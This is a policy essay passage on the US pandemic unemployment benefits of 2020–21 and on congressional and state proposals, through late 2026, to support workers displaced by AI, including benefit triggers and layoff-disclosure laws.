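Congress's response to the pandemic in March 2020 is the best reason to doubt that help for displaced workers will come late. As COVID-19 spread, governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home, and the US lost 22 million jobs in two months. President Trump signed the CARES Act on 27 March, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. The Act included the largest expansion of unemployment benefits in American history. Even Dodd–Frank, which was quick by the usual standards, had taken nearly two years from the start of the financial crisis.

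### What the law provided

States run ordinary unemployment insurance. It typically replaces about half of a worker's lost wages, usually for up to 26 weeks, and excludes the self-employed. In 2019 only 28% of unemployed people received it. The CARES Act added three temporary programmes at federal expense. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19*, give their costs:

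| Programme | What it offered | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly supplement | $600 a week on top of any other unemployment benefit, until the end of July 2020 | $282 billion |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Benefits for the self-employed, gig workers and others whom the ordinary system left out | $80 billion |
| Extra weeks | 13 more weeks for people who had used up their state benefits, later raised to 53 | $29 billion |

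The law also let states drop the usual one-week wait, and recipients no longer had to show they were looking for work. States paid $572 billion in ordinary and emergency benefits to 31 million people in 2020.

### Why the supplement was a flat $600

Democrats had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages in full, but Eugene Scalia, the labour secretary, told them that the states' computers could not do it. The Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Insurance During COVID-19* (2021), the record of a June 2020 hearing, includes accounts of the negotiations from both Scalia and Senator Ron Wyden. Wyden complained of "Bronze Age technology", and Scalia said that some systems were 40 years old and that one governor had brought in programmers from Latvia. Negotiators settled on $600 because it was roughly the gap between the average US wage and the average benefit.

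States already calculated each applicant's average weekly wage, as RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) points out. But many systems could not use that figure to customise payments, according to Marketplace's *There are better ways to structure unemployment benefits* (2020), and some states were looking for retired programmers who knew a 50-year-old computer language.

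Suppose a cook earned $400 a week and her state replaced half of it. She would get $200 from the state and $600 from the federal government, for a total of $800, twice her old pay. A federal supplement of only $200 would have replaced her wage exactly. If the state replaced half of wages, anyone who had earned less than $1,200 a week got more from benefits than from work, because half of $1,200 plus $600 is $1,200. In Mississippi, the average benefit rose from $213 a week to $813.

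### What the money did

Ganong and colleagues report that the median recipient's benefit rose from 50% of their old wage to 145%, and workers in the lowest-paid fifth typically got more than 200%. Expanded benefits lowered the official poverty rate in 2020 by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, and by 2.5 points among Black households. The true effect was probably larger, since the survey behind the official rate recorded only 40% of the benefits states paid.

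In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022) used the bank records of JPMorgan Chase customers to test whether paying people more than they had earned discouraged them from looking for work. When the $600 weekly supplement ended, the share of recipients who found a new job each week rose from 1.6% to 2.4%, still about half the rate before the pandemic. They also compared workers who had lost different shares of their benefit. A worker whose regular benefit was $200 a week lost three-quarters of the total payment, while one whose regular benefit was $600 lost half, so the first should have been in more of a hurry to find work.

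Low-paid workers responded only slightly more. Doubling the benefit lengthened unemployment by only 6–11%. The economists estimate that without the $600, another 840,000 people would have been in work by July 2020, when employment was 13 million below its February level. The bank records cover only people who received benefits by direct deposit, and about half of all benefits in 2020 went onto prepaid cards.

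The small effect might not recur. Many people were waiting to go back to a job that still existed, and about 70% of those who left unemployment in the spring of 2020 returned to their old employer. The economists attribute about half of the gap between their estimate and earlier, larger ones to conditions like this that were specific to the pandemic. They attribute the other half to the supplement being temporary and jobs being scarce, which could also be true in another emergency.

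In the summer of 2021, 26 states ended at least one of the federal programmes early, which gave researchers a second test. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2022) followed 16,253 recipients and compared states that withdrew with states that did not. By early September, the cut-off had reduced the share receiving benefits by 36.3 percentage points but raised the share in work by only 6.8 points. The average person lost $2,529 in benefits and earned an extra $292.

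In *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Increase Unemployment?*, Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2023) used a government household survey and found that the rate at which unemployed people aged 25 to 54 moved into work rose by about two-thirds in states that ended the benefits early. But an earlier version of the study estimated that if every state had ended them in June, the national unemployment rate would have been only 0.3 percentage points lower, which is close to the estimate by Coombs and colleagues. Generous benefits kept some people out of work in 2021, but most of those who lost them did not quickly find a job.

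### Late payments and fraud

The first states began paying the supplement on 4 April, eight days after Trump signed the law. On average, states took 25 days to pay it and 38 days to make a first payment to the self-employed, for whom they had to build a new programme. This was fast compared with the two years states usually get to adopt a new policy, but slow for people who had rent to pay. By the end of April, states had paid only 47% of the year's initial claims.

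Ganong and colleagues measured how long people waited for benefits by looking at the back pay in their first payments. In 2019 a first payment typically covered two weeks. In 2020 it covered three weeks for ordinary claimants and six or seven for people on Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. People who waited a month longer than others cut their spending by ten percentage points more.

States paid claims faster by checking them less. They relaxed the rule that former employers confirm a claim, and people applying as self-employed at first only had to state that they were eligible. Many states did not compare claims with records of deaths, prisoners or new hires, and organised criminals used stolen identities to collect benefits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used a statistical model and a sample of claims to estimate total fraud. GAO's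 *Unemployment Insurance* puts it at $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of all benefits paid. States had recovered only $1.2 billion of it by May 2023. The Department of Labor replied that the model "likely overestimates" fraud, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), but it did not dispute that fraud was rampant early on.

Many states therefore paid claims late and also checked them poorly. Better computers would have helped with both problems, because automatic checks would have let states pay claims both quickly and correctly.

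### How the benefits ended

The agreement of March 2020 lasted about four months. In May the House passed a bill to continue the $600 supplement until January 2021. The administration and most Senate Republicans objected that the supplement paid people not to work. Senator Chuck Grassley read out letters from employers who could not get their staff back, one of whom wrote, "Suddenly, the government became our competitor." In late July, the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, proposed a smaller supplement, to be followed by a benefit based on past wages. Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee objected that states would have to take staff off the backlog of claims to reprogram their systems. Neither proposal became law, and the supplement lapsed at the end of July. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Analysis Finds Massive Drop in Wage Replacement Rates*, the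 share of lost wages replaced for a median earner fell by nearly 90 percentage points.

Trump briefly used disaster-relief money to pay $300 a week in the autumn. In late December Congress renewed the programmes until March 2021 with a $300 weekly supplement. It also required stricter checks on claims (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Democrats then extended the programmes to September 2021 in a budget bill that no Republican supported.

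By the spring of 2021, employers had about 8 million vacancies and blamed the benefits. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had urged Congress to pass the CARES Act, called in May for an end to the $300 weekly supplement. Twenty-six states withdrew from the federal programmes early, and all but one had a Republican governor. In *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2021) count over 2 million workers who lost their benefits entirely in June and over 1 million who lost the $300 a week. *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits During Covid-19 Recession* (Whittaker and Isaacs, 2022) reports that courts in Indiana and Maryland ordered those states to keep paying.

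| | Pandemic unemployment benefits |
|---|---|
| Problem widely recognised | March 2020 |
| Proposed | March 2020 |
| Enacted | 27 March 2020 |
| In operation | April 2020; May 2020 in many states for the self-employed |
| Weakened | July 2020 and June 2021; ended September 2021 |

### Why Congress moved so fast

Unemployment jumped from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.7% in April. Isaacs and Whittaker (2020), in *Comparing the Congressional Response to the Great Recession and the COVID-19-Related Recession*, compare this with the recession that began in December 2007, when unemployment took almost two years to climb from 5% to 10%. Congress first extended benefits on 30 June 2008, seven months into that recession. It added a supplement of just $25 a week in February 2009 and offered nothing to the self-employed. It had to amend and renew the extra weeks of benefits repeatedly, and passed 12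 laws on emergency benefits in under five years.

The seven-month delay was not a serious failing, because economists did not officially date the start of the recession until December 2008. But the recession developed more slowly than the pandemic crisis and got a smaller response, delivered in instalments, even though it was the worst since the 1930s.

Job losses in 2020 also reached every state, and no American company or industry had caused them. Governments had closed the workplaces, so it was hard to blame laid-off workers for being unprepared. The political scientist Sarah Binder, interviewed for Brookings' *The politics of Congress's COVID-19 response*, thinks Congress passed the law more out of fear of blame than out of statesmanship. She also thinks that Congress may need a crisis to act, but that a crisis is often not enough.

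Business wanted the law too. It contained about $500 billion for loans to companies and others, and a separate programme to help small firms keep paying their staff. Binder describes the deal as enlarging the pie, with each party getting its main priority instead of giving something up. The government borrowed the money, so the law imposed no new tax that an industry might have fought. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress is moving fast on a coronavirus economic rescue* (2020) noted that Republicans were accepting record deficits and Democrats were accepting aid to business.

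This makes the pandemic a weaker counterexample than it first appears. The argument that organised interests delay policy applies to measures with well-funded, organised opponents, and the emergency benefits had hardly any in March 2020. They were still controversial. Four Republican senators tried to cap them at a worker's old wage, but their amendment failed 48–48, short of the 60 votes it needed. Good Authority's *Congress moved quickly on the massive emergency spending bill* (2020) explains that McConnell allowed the vote under rules that made failure almost certain, because he did not want his party blamed for wrecking the deal. The Senate then passed the bill 96–0.

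### Slow and fast displacement by AI

| Condition in 2020 | If AI displaces workers over many years | If it displaces them within months |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden shock | No | Yes |
| Losses in every district | Eventually, but a few at a time | Probably, though unevenly |
| Nobody to blame | No | No |
| Business support | Unlikely | Possible if sales fall too |
| Borrowed money | Hard to sustain | Likely at first |

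Slow displacement would meet almost none of these conditions, and the evidence so far looks more like slow displacement, with employers hiring fewer people rather than making mass layoffs. If displacement is slow, the response to the 2008 recession would be a better guide than the CARES Act. Even that may overstate the likely response, because unemployment doubled in that recession.

Fast displacement could well produce another emergency law within weeks. Members of Congress would again fear being blamed for doing nothing, and the states already have systems for paying unemployment benefits. But a restaurant that closed in 2020 had lost its income and wanted its cooks available when it reopened. A company that replaces its accountants with software has no such reason to care what happens to them, and its profits may be rising. It might still support benefits if so many people lost their jobs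 that its own customers stopped buying.

Voters could also assign blame more easily, to employers and AI companies, which might increase the pressure to help. But it would also increase the pressure to tax those companies, and a tax would create the opponents that the CARES Act avoided. Borrowing would postpone that argument, but in 2020 it was unusually cheap because interest rates were close to zero. People also expected the emergency to pass, whereas displaced accountants might need support for years.

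A flat supplement would also suit them badly. A lawyer who had earned $3,000 a week and got a capped state benefit of $500 plus the $600 supplement would receive $1,100, or 37% of her old pay, while the cook would get 200%.

### Emergency money and lasting reform

All three programmes had ended by the end of September 2021. Ordinary unemployment benefits went back to replacing about half of wages and excluding the self-employed, partly because of how they are funded. The federal government borrowed to fund the emergency programmes, but states fund ordinary benefits mainly through payroll taxes on employers, who therefore have a reason to resist a permanent increase in benefits.

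Modernising the states' unemployment computer systems should have been much less contentious, and in 2021 Congress gave states money for this and for preventing fraud. In 2023 it took back hundreds of millions of dollars in a deal to raise the federal debt limit, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). In September 2023, GAO reported that the Department of Labor had not fully carried out 16 of the 26 improvements GAO had recommended since 2018.

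Congress can use an emergency to bring about lasting change. The stimulus law of February 2009 set aside up to $7 billion for states that permanently widened access to unemployment benefits, and most states claimed at least some of it. The CARES Act offered states no such incentive. Ganong and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent version of the programme for the self-employed, so that states can work out how to verify claims while few people are applying. Such a programme could also cover some of the people AI is most likely to affect. The 2020 version paid people whose job offers had fallen through because of the pandemic, but not graduates without a job offer.

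## Bills in the US Congress for workers displaced by AI

Members of Congress have introduced or drafted at least a dozen bills on AI and jobs since 2025, even though there has been no sharp rise in unemployment like the one that prompted the emergency benefits of 2020. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, but their sponsors can reintroduce them.

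| Bill | Date | Main sponsors | What it would do | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Hawley (Republican), Warner (Democrat) | Make employers report AI's effects on their staff | No new funding |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | December 2025 | Banks, Husted (Republicans), Hassan, Hickenlooper (Democrats) | Improve data and forecasts | $53.5 million over five years |
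| AI Workforce Training Act | February 2026 | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Subsidise training by employers | Tax credit |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | August 2026 | Casar, Foushee, Jacobs (Democrats) | Create publicly funded jobs | Tax on AI companies |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | Kelly (Democrat) | Set up a trust fund for workers | Tax on technology companies |
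| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 (draft) | Wyden, Schumer, Bennet, Warren (Democrats) | Raise and extend unemployment benefits | Federal funds, with a separate data-centre tax |

The three bills with sponsors from both parties would cost little, and none would pay workers who have lost their jobs. Only Democrats have sponsored the bills that would pay or hire displaced workers.

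### Counting AI layoffs and training workers

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, reviews six bills from the year to mid-March 2026, including the first three in the table. At least four of the six had sponsors from both parties. Most of the bills' provisions would either collect data on AI's effects or support training.

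The bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter. The reports would cover layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled posts related to AI, according to the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. The data on unfilled posts may be the most useful, since AI seems to be affecting hiring more than layoffs. They would also be the hardest to check, because there is little record of a job that a company never advertised. Employers would also be judging their own motives, and might blame AI to impress investors or avoid mentioning it to escape criticism.

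The PREPARE Act would spend $53.5 million over five years, about a tenth of what Congress set aside for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022 alone. The largest share, $24 million, would go to forecasts of employment in occupations sensitive to AI. Employers already have to give notice of mass layoffs, and the bill would make them disclose when AI was a substantial factor. The bill would only study a rapid retraining programme for displaced workers, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

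Under the AI Workforce Training Act, employers could claim a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 a year for each employee. The credit might prevent some layoffs by making existing staff more useful, but it would not help workers who have already lost their jobs.

Warner has two other bills. One, with the Republican Mike Rounds, would set up a commission of industry experts, academics, policymakers and members of Congress to propose "practical solutions", according to GovCIO Media's *Lawmakers Eye Coordinated Strategy for AI Workforce Development*. The other would let AI companies voluntarily share data on how people use their models at work, and agencies could not hold a refusal against a company.

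GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilots and grants could grow quickly enough if AI displaced workers faster than past technologies did. A three-year pilot that began in 2027 would produce results in 2030, the year Amodei's five-year forecast ends.

### Making AI companies pay

House Democrats Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs want to tax AI and spend the money on jobs. Their tax would apply to tokens, the small units of data that AI models process and that developers often charge for. A company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was more. These rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%.

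Rep. Greg Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the money would fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and non-profits for work such as building housing and caring for children and old people. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists 17 eligible fields and $20 million a year for statistics on AI's effects.

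At the starting rate, the tax would raise about $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue. If a job cost $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, that would fund 50,000 jobs. But a one-percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate means about 1.7 million more people out of work. To employ most of them, the programme would need a much higher tax rate or far more AI revenue.

Linking the rate to unemployment also has a drawback, because a financial crisis that raised unemployment would raise the tax just as AI companies' sales might be falling. Companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, would owe the tax only if they used them to cut labour costs. The tax authorities would have to judge a company's motive, as regulators did under the Volcker rule.

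Senator Mark Kelly took a year to turn a similar idea into a bill. In September 2025, he published a plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" that leading AI companies would pay into (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Releases AI for America*). His September 2026 bill would create a federal trust fund and charge the companies that benefit most from AI (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The money would pay for training, paid work that leads to a qualification, national service jobs and stronger unemployment benefits.

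Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has gone further. In October 2025, his committee staff published a report calling for a robot tax and a 32-hour working week. The report warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years, but the staff got this number by asking ChatGPT to assess occupations, so it is very weak evidence.

In 2026 Sanders proposed a public wealth fund. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* says that the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity into the fund, in shares. But because everyone would share the fund, it would replace little of a displaced worker's salary. If it held $1 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $118 a year.

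### Wyden's changes to unemployment insurance

A bill from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would mostly improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead of creating a new programme for workers displaced by AI. Wyden released it as "draft legislation" on 23 October 2026, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

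The draft text from the Senate Finance Committee would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and to replace 75% of a worker's earnings, up to a state cap. The cap would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If the average wage were $1,500 and the state set its cap at the minimum of $1,000, a cook who had earned $400 a week would get $300, and a lawyer who had earned $3,000 would get $1,000. The lawyer would still lose two-thirds of her income, but she would get twice as much as under a $500 cap. States would recalculate the minimum for their cap every year, which would end one source of policy drift.

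States would have until January 2028 to comply. If a state refused, its employers would lose a federal tax credit and could owe $420 a year per worker in federal unemployment tax instead of the usual $42. Governors who refused would hear complaints from employers. But even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, many workers might wait almost a year for the higher benefits.

Two parts of the bill could help people whom AI displaces or keeps from getting hired:

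- **Transition Wages** would support displaced workers while they retrained. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, cites one report of up to 26 additional weeks and another of support for up to two years. Applicants would face the old problem of proving why they lost their jobs.
- **A jobseeker's allowance** would help people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, such as gig workers. In a 2025 version of Wyden's overhaul, summarised in Sen. Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), it was worth $250 a week, usually for 26 weeks. People newly entering the labour force could claim it, so it would have reached graduates who could not find a first job.

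Wyden put his tax in a separate bill, which would charge data-centre operators an excise tax and take away several tax breaks, an idea he had first published in August (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). Congress could therefore pass the benefits even if the industry defeated the tax, unlike the help for workers in the Waxman–Markey bill. But if the tax failed, the benefits would have no source of money. If 2 million people each drew $500 a week for 26 extra weeks, the benefits would cost $26 billion.

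The Trump administration is moving to tighten the conditions for unemployment benefits. In November 2026, the Department of Labor proposed in *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) that people claiming benefits complete at least five job-search activities a week or meet an equivalent test. The department can make this change through rulemaking, without a vote in Congress.

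### Obstruction or ordinary inactivity

Most bills fail even without organised opposition. In recent Congresses, only about 2% of bills have become law. If each of a dozen bills independently has a 2% chance of passing, there is about a 78% chance that all twelve will fail. We should therefore expect every worker bill to have failed so far, even if these bills met no more resistance than the average bill.

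Wyden's overhaul long predates the current interest in AI. The Senate Finance Committee (2021) published a first draft in April 2021. That September, Wyden, then the committee's chair, planned to put a reduced version into the Democrats' budget bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wyden Aims to Use Budget Bill to Mandate 26 Weeks* (2021). Democrats controlled both chambers, and a budget bill needed no Republican votes, but the overhaul never became law. Wyden tried again in October 2023 and July 2025, and Congress.wiki records no progress on the 2025 version after the day he introduced it.

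| | Bills on AI and jobs | Wyden's unemployment overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| Problem widely recognised | 2026 | March 2020 |
| Proposed | 2025 | April 2021 |
| Enacted | Not by December 2026 | Not by December 2026 |
| In operation | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Weakened | Not applicable | Not applicable |

AI companies can hardly be responsible for the more than five years of inaction on the overhaul. Employers in general had more reason to resist it, because their payroll taxes fund ordinary benefits. The enactment delay on AI itself has barely begun, because the first bills were introduced before the problem was widely recognised.

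The clearest opposition so far has been to a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in draft in June 2026. Its provisions include disclosure of AI in layoff notices and a study of rapid "adjustment assistance" for displaced workers, according to *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) from Trahan's office. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee. But the draft also covered cybersecurity, research and catastrophic risks, so we cannot infer that anyone objected to the provisions for workers.

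According to Legis1, a House committee advanced ten other AI bills on 25 June 2026, although some Democrats complained that it had blocked their priorities. A committee's majority decides which bills to consider, so it can stop a bill without a vote or an explanation. This makes the committee a veto point, but does not show whether companies influenced the decision.

Lobbying disclosures would not settle the matter either. They show which bills a company lobbied on, but not whether it was for or against them. That leaves public statements, and those from the technology industry are friendlier than the same-position claim would predict:

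- Amodei suggested in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models could go to the government for redistribution. He acknowledged that this was against his economic interest.
- In October 2025, Anthropic published a range of policy ideas, from training grants to taxes on tokens and a national wealth fund. It presented them as ideas to explore rather than as policies it endorsed.
- Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has called for a tax on AI tokens and robots. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on tokens.
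- Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, backed Kelly's bill, alongside the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, according to Sen. Mark Kelly's office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

Gates and Shirley no longer run an AI company, and DuckDuckGo is small compared with the leading developers. A harder test is whether those developers will support a particular tax. Casar's tax on revenue would start at 3%, the rate Amodei suggested, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes before Congress. Their silence suggests that general statements in favour of redistribution are a poor guide to what a company will do about a bill, though it hardly amounts to obstruction. Companies can also use super PACs to influence elections long before any bill reaches a vote.

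None of this confirms the same-position claim for the worker bills, but the next Congress will be a better test. Democrats will control it from January 2027, and Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee again, so Republican control of the committee will no longer explain any lack of progress. A bill would still have to overcome a filibuster or go through budget reconciliation, and President Trump could veto it either way.

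### The case for waiting

Congress has good reasons not to pass a large programme yet. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and experts quoted in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) thought AI might do more to change people's tasks than to cause mass unemployment. If they are right, training within companies may matter more than longer benefits. Congress could also choose the wrong kind of help. Trade Adjustment Assistance trained many people for office jobs that software later took over, and a programme designed in 2027 could train people for jobs that are automated much sooner.

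Taxes carry a similar risk. In *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, the columnist Robert Robb argues that Kelly's fund rests on the premature assumption that AI developers are making oversized profits. Robb also expects other companies to adopt AI gradually, because changing how they work is difficult and risky. His criticism of Kelly's 2025 plan was reasonable, since the plan did not say how the government would charge AI companies. It has less force against a tax like Casar's, which would raise little if AI revenue turned out to be small.

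GovAI warns that Congress could waste money by overreacting or leave workers without support by preparing too little. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. How much Congress should prepare depends partly on how easily it could correct a mistake. It could cancel a pilot or lower a tax within a year or two, but the states would need much longer to build a working benefits system after mass layoffs had begun.

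The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for retraining programmes than for unemployment insurance, because the content of retraining depends on which jobs AI leaves. A higher maximum benefit or better state computer systems would help in any recession. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* accordingly argues for strengthening support for people who lose a job for any reason.

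### Why insurance is easier to agree on early

Waiting also weakens political support for insurance, which is easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will need it. If 100 workers each pay 1 and the 25 who lose their jobs each receive 4, all 100 have reason to join before they know who those 25 will be. Once they know, the other 75 would be paying in and getting nothing back, and could vote the fund down.

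Support can collapse even before anyone loses a job. Suppose a forecast shows that 40 of the workers, who do routine office work, have a 50% chance of losing their jobs, while the other 60 have a chance of only about 8%. There are still 25 expected losses, 20 in the first group and five in the second, but an office worker can now expect to receive twice what she pays, while a worker in the safer group can expect about a third. The 60 are the majority, and they have reason to vote no unless they are very averse to risk or care about the other 40.

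This creates a problem for the bills that GovAI reviewed. Better forecasts of which occupations AI will affect would help workers choose what to train for and help governments decide where to send aid. But they would also show many voters that their own jobs are probably safe. If Congress waits for good forecasts before it considers insurance, fewer people may want to pay for it. Congress would do better to pass the insurance first, or at least at the same time.

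Real voters are less selfish than those in the example, and they are often unsure of their own prospects. Someone in a safe job may worry about her children or about losing customers, and a forecast can be wrong. Support could therefore fall as it does in the example, but it need not.

### How an automatic trigger works

A trigger lets Congress agree on the insurance now and pay for most of it only if job losses arrive. News reports, including CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), describe Wyden's bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps. Blake puts the threshold at 8.5%. The 2025 version would have been more generous than this, because 52 was the number of extra weeks, on top of the regular 26:

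| Unemployment rate, averaged over three months | Extra weeks of benefits |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 |
| 6.5% | 26 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 8.5% | 52 |

It would also start thirteen extra weeks everywhere if the national average rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months, even if unemployment was still below 5.5%.

A trigger makes help the default, so the 75 workers who kept their jobs in the example above could no longer stop the payments by doing nothing. They would have to get Congress to repeal the trigger. Trade Adjustment Assistance and the larger health insurance subsidies lapsed because their supporters needed a new vote to extend them. Congress could still repeal a trigger through a budget bill, as it did with many of the clean-energy credits in 2025, but it would have to do so while unemployment was high and the beneficiaries were easy to see.

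How soon workers would get help depends largely on the thresholds in the trigger. US unemployment has reached 8.5% in only four periods since the Second World War: the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 crisis and 2020. For the rate to rise from 4.0% to 8.5%, about 7.7 million more people would have to be out of work and looking for a job. The lower thresholds would bring help sooner, but slow displacement by AI might not trigger any of them.

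Suppose unemployment starts at 4.0% and rises by 0.4 percentage points a year. The extra benefits would never start under the test for sudden changes, because the rate never rises by half a point within 12 months. Unemployment would take nearly four years to reach 5.5% and more than 11 years to reach 8.5%. If a million people lost their jobs within a year, the rate would rise by about 0.6 points and the extra 13 weeks would begin, but they would not begin if the same losses were spread over three years.

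Slow displacement would also expose a flaw in the existing extended benefits programme. One of its triggers requires the share of workers receiving benefits to be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. If AI raised that share permanently, it would soon be no higher than in the previous two years, and the extra weeks of benefits would stop even though workers' prospects had not improved. The 2025 version would have removed this condition.

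A trigger can also miss losses that are severe but local. Suppose a state has 5 million workers and 4% unemployment, and a city of 400,000 workers loses 20,000 jobs when its call centres and back offices close. The city's unemployment rate rises from 4% to 9%, but the state's rises only to 4.4%. Workers in the city get no extra weeks of benefits under the state or national thresholds unless unemployment is also rising elsewhere.

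Congress could add triggers based on conditions in individual cities or on how long people take to find work, but statistics for small areas are less reliable and would cause more false alarms. These would be tolerable because the extra weeks would go only to people who had used up their ordinary benefits and still had no job, most of whom would need the money even if the alarm was false. At $500 a week, 13 extra weeks for 500,000 people would cost at most $3.25 billion.

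Extra weeks of unemployment insurance would not be enough if AI permanently removed a large share of jobs, and Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that displacement on that scale would require other policies. Unemployment insurance helps people while they look for work, and even 78 weeks of it would only postpone the problem for someone whose occupation no longer existed. It would, however, give Congress more than a year to debate what should follow.

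## State laws on AI and the attempt to override them

States can act when Congress does not, because they run unemployment insurance and can set their own rules on layoffs and on how employers use software. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom signed several laws on AI at work in September 2026 and said, "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership." States also tend to have fewer veto points than Congress. Most state legislatures pass bills by simple majority, and in California and New York one party holds both chambers and the governor's office.

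States have less money, though. Nearly all of them must balance their budgets, so they would struggle to pay for generous benefits in a recession, when their tax revenue falls. Their laws on AI and work have mostly been cheap measures that require employers to disclose something or have a person check a decision.

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, could remove even these. Congress and the White House have tried several versions since 2025. The effect of each on displaced workers depends on whether it overrides state rules on using AI at work or only those on building AI models.

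### Layoff notices

Since 1988, federal law has required large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but it does not require them to say whether AI was the cause. In March 2025, New York's labour department added a question about automation to the state's notice form. Because the change did not need a vote in the legislature, lobbyists had no bill to oppose.

Employers have not needed to fight New York's disclosure requirement. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no layoff notice in the state has cited AI. Employers across the country blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in 2026, so it is hard to believe that none of New York's layoffs involved it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the state has not made clear what counts or whether employers must answer.

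New York's legislature approved a stronger measure in June 2026, as the Post-Journal reported in *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report every year on workers displaced by AI, hours cut, jobs created and posts left unfilled. Unions including the Teamsters backed the bill, but in late August they were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

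California enacted its requirement as SB 951, but only after legislators had cut the bill back. The April 2026 version would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before technology displaced a certain number of workers, and barred them from dismissing those workers during that time, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026). Employers would also have had to tell government bodies when technology disrupted their hiring. A later analysis by the California Assembly describes a notice period of 60 days. The law that Newsom signed on 30 September only adds information about AI to the layoff notices that California already required. It doesn't change the size of layoff that triggers a notice, the 60-day period or the penalties, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a summary by the law firm Littler.

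The state's union federation sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, objected that the 90-day version defined displacement so broadly that it could cover routine business decisions. The bill still became law, but the final version contains little that would slow a layoff.

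The law will also not cover gradual job losses. A mass layoff in California generally means at least 50 people within 30 days, so a company that used AI to eliminate 200 jobs, ten a month, would not have to give notice. When the law takes effect in July 2027, employers will still have to judge for themselves whether AI "substantially" caused a layoff. The state will publish a summary of the notices every quarter and study AI's effect on hiring, which may reveal more than the notices.

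Connecticut's legislature passed a broader AI law that includes a similar disclosure requirement, and it took effect in October 2026. Together, the three states have about 63 million residents, fewer than one in five Americans.
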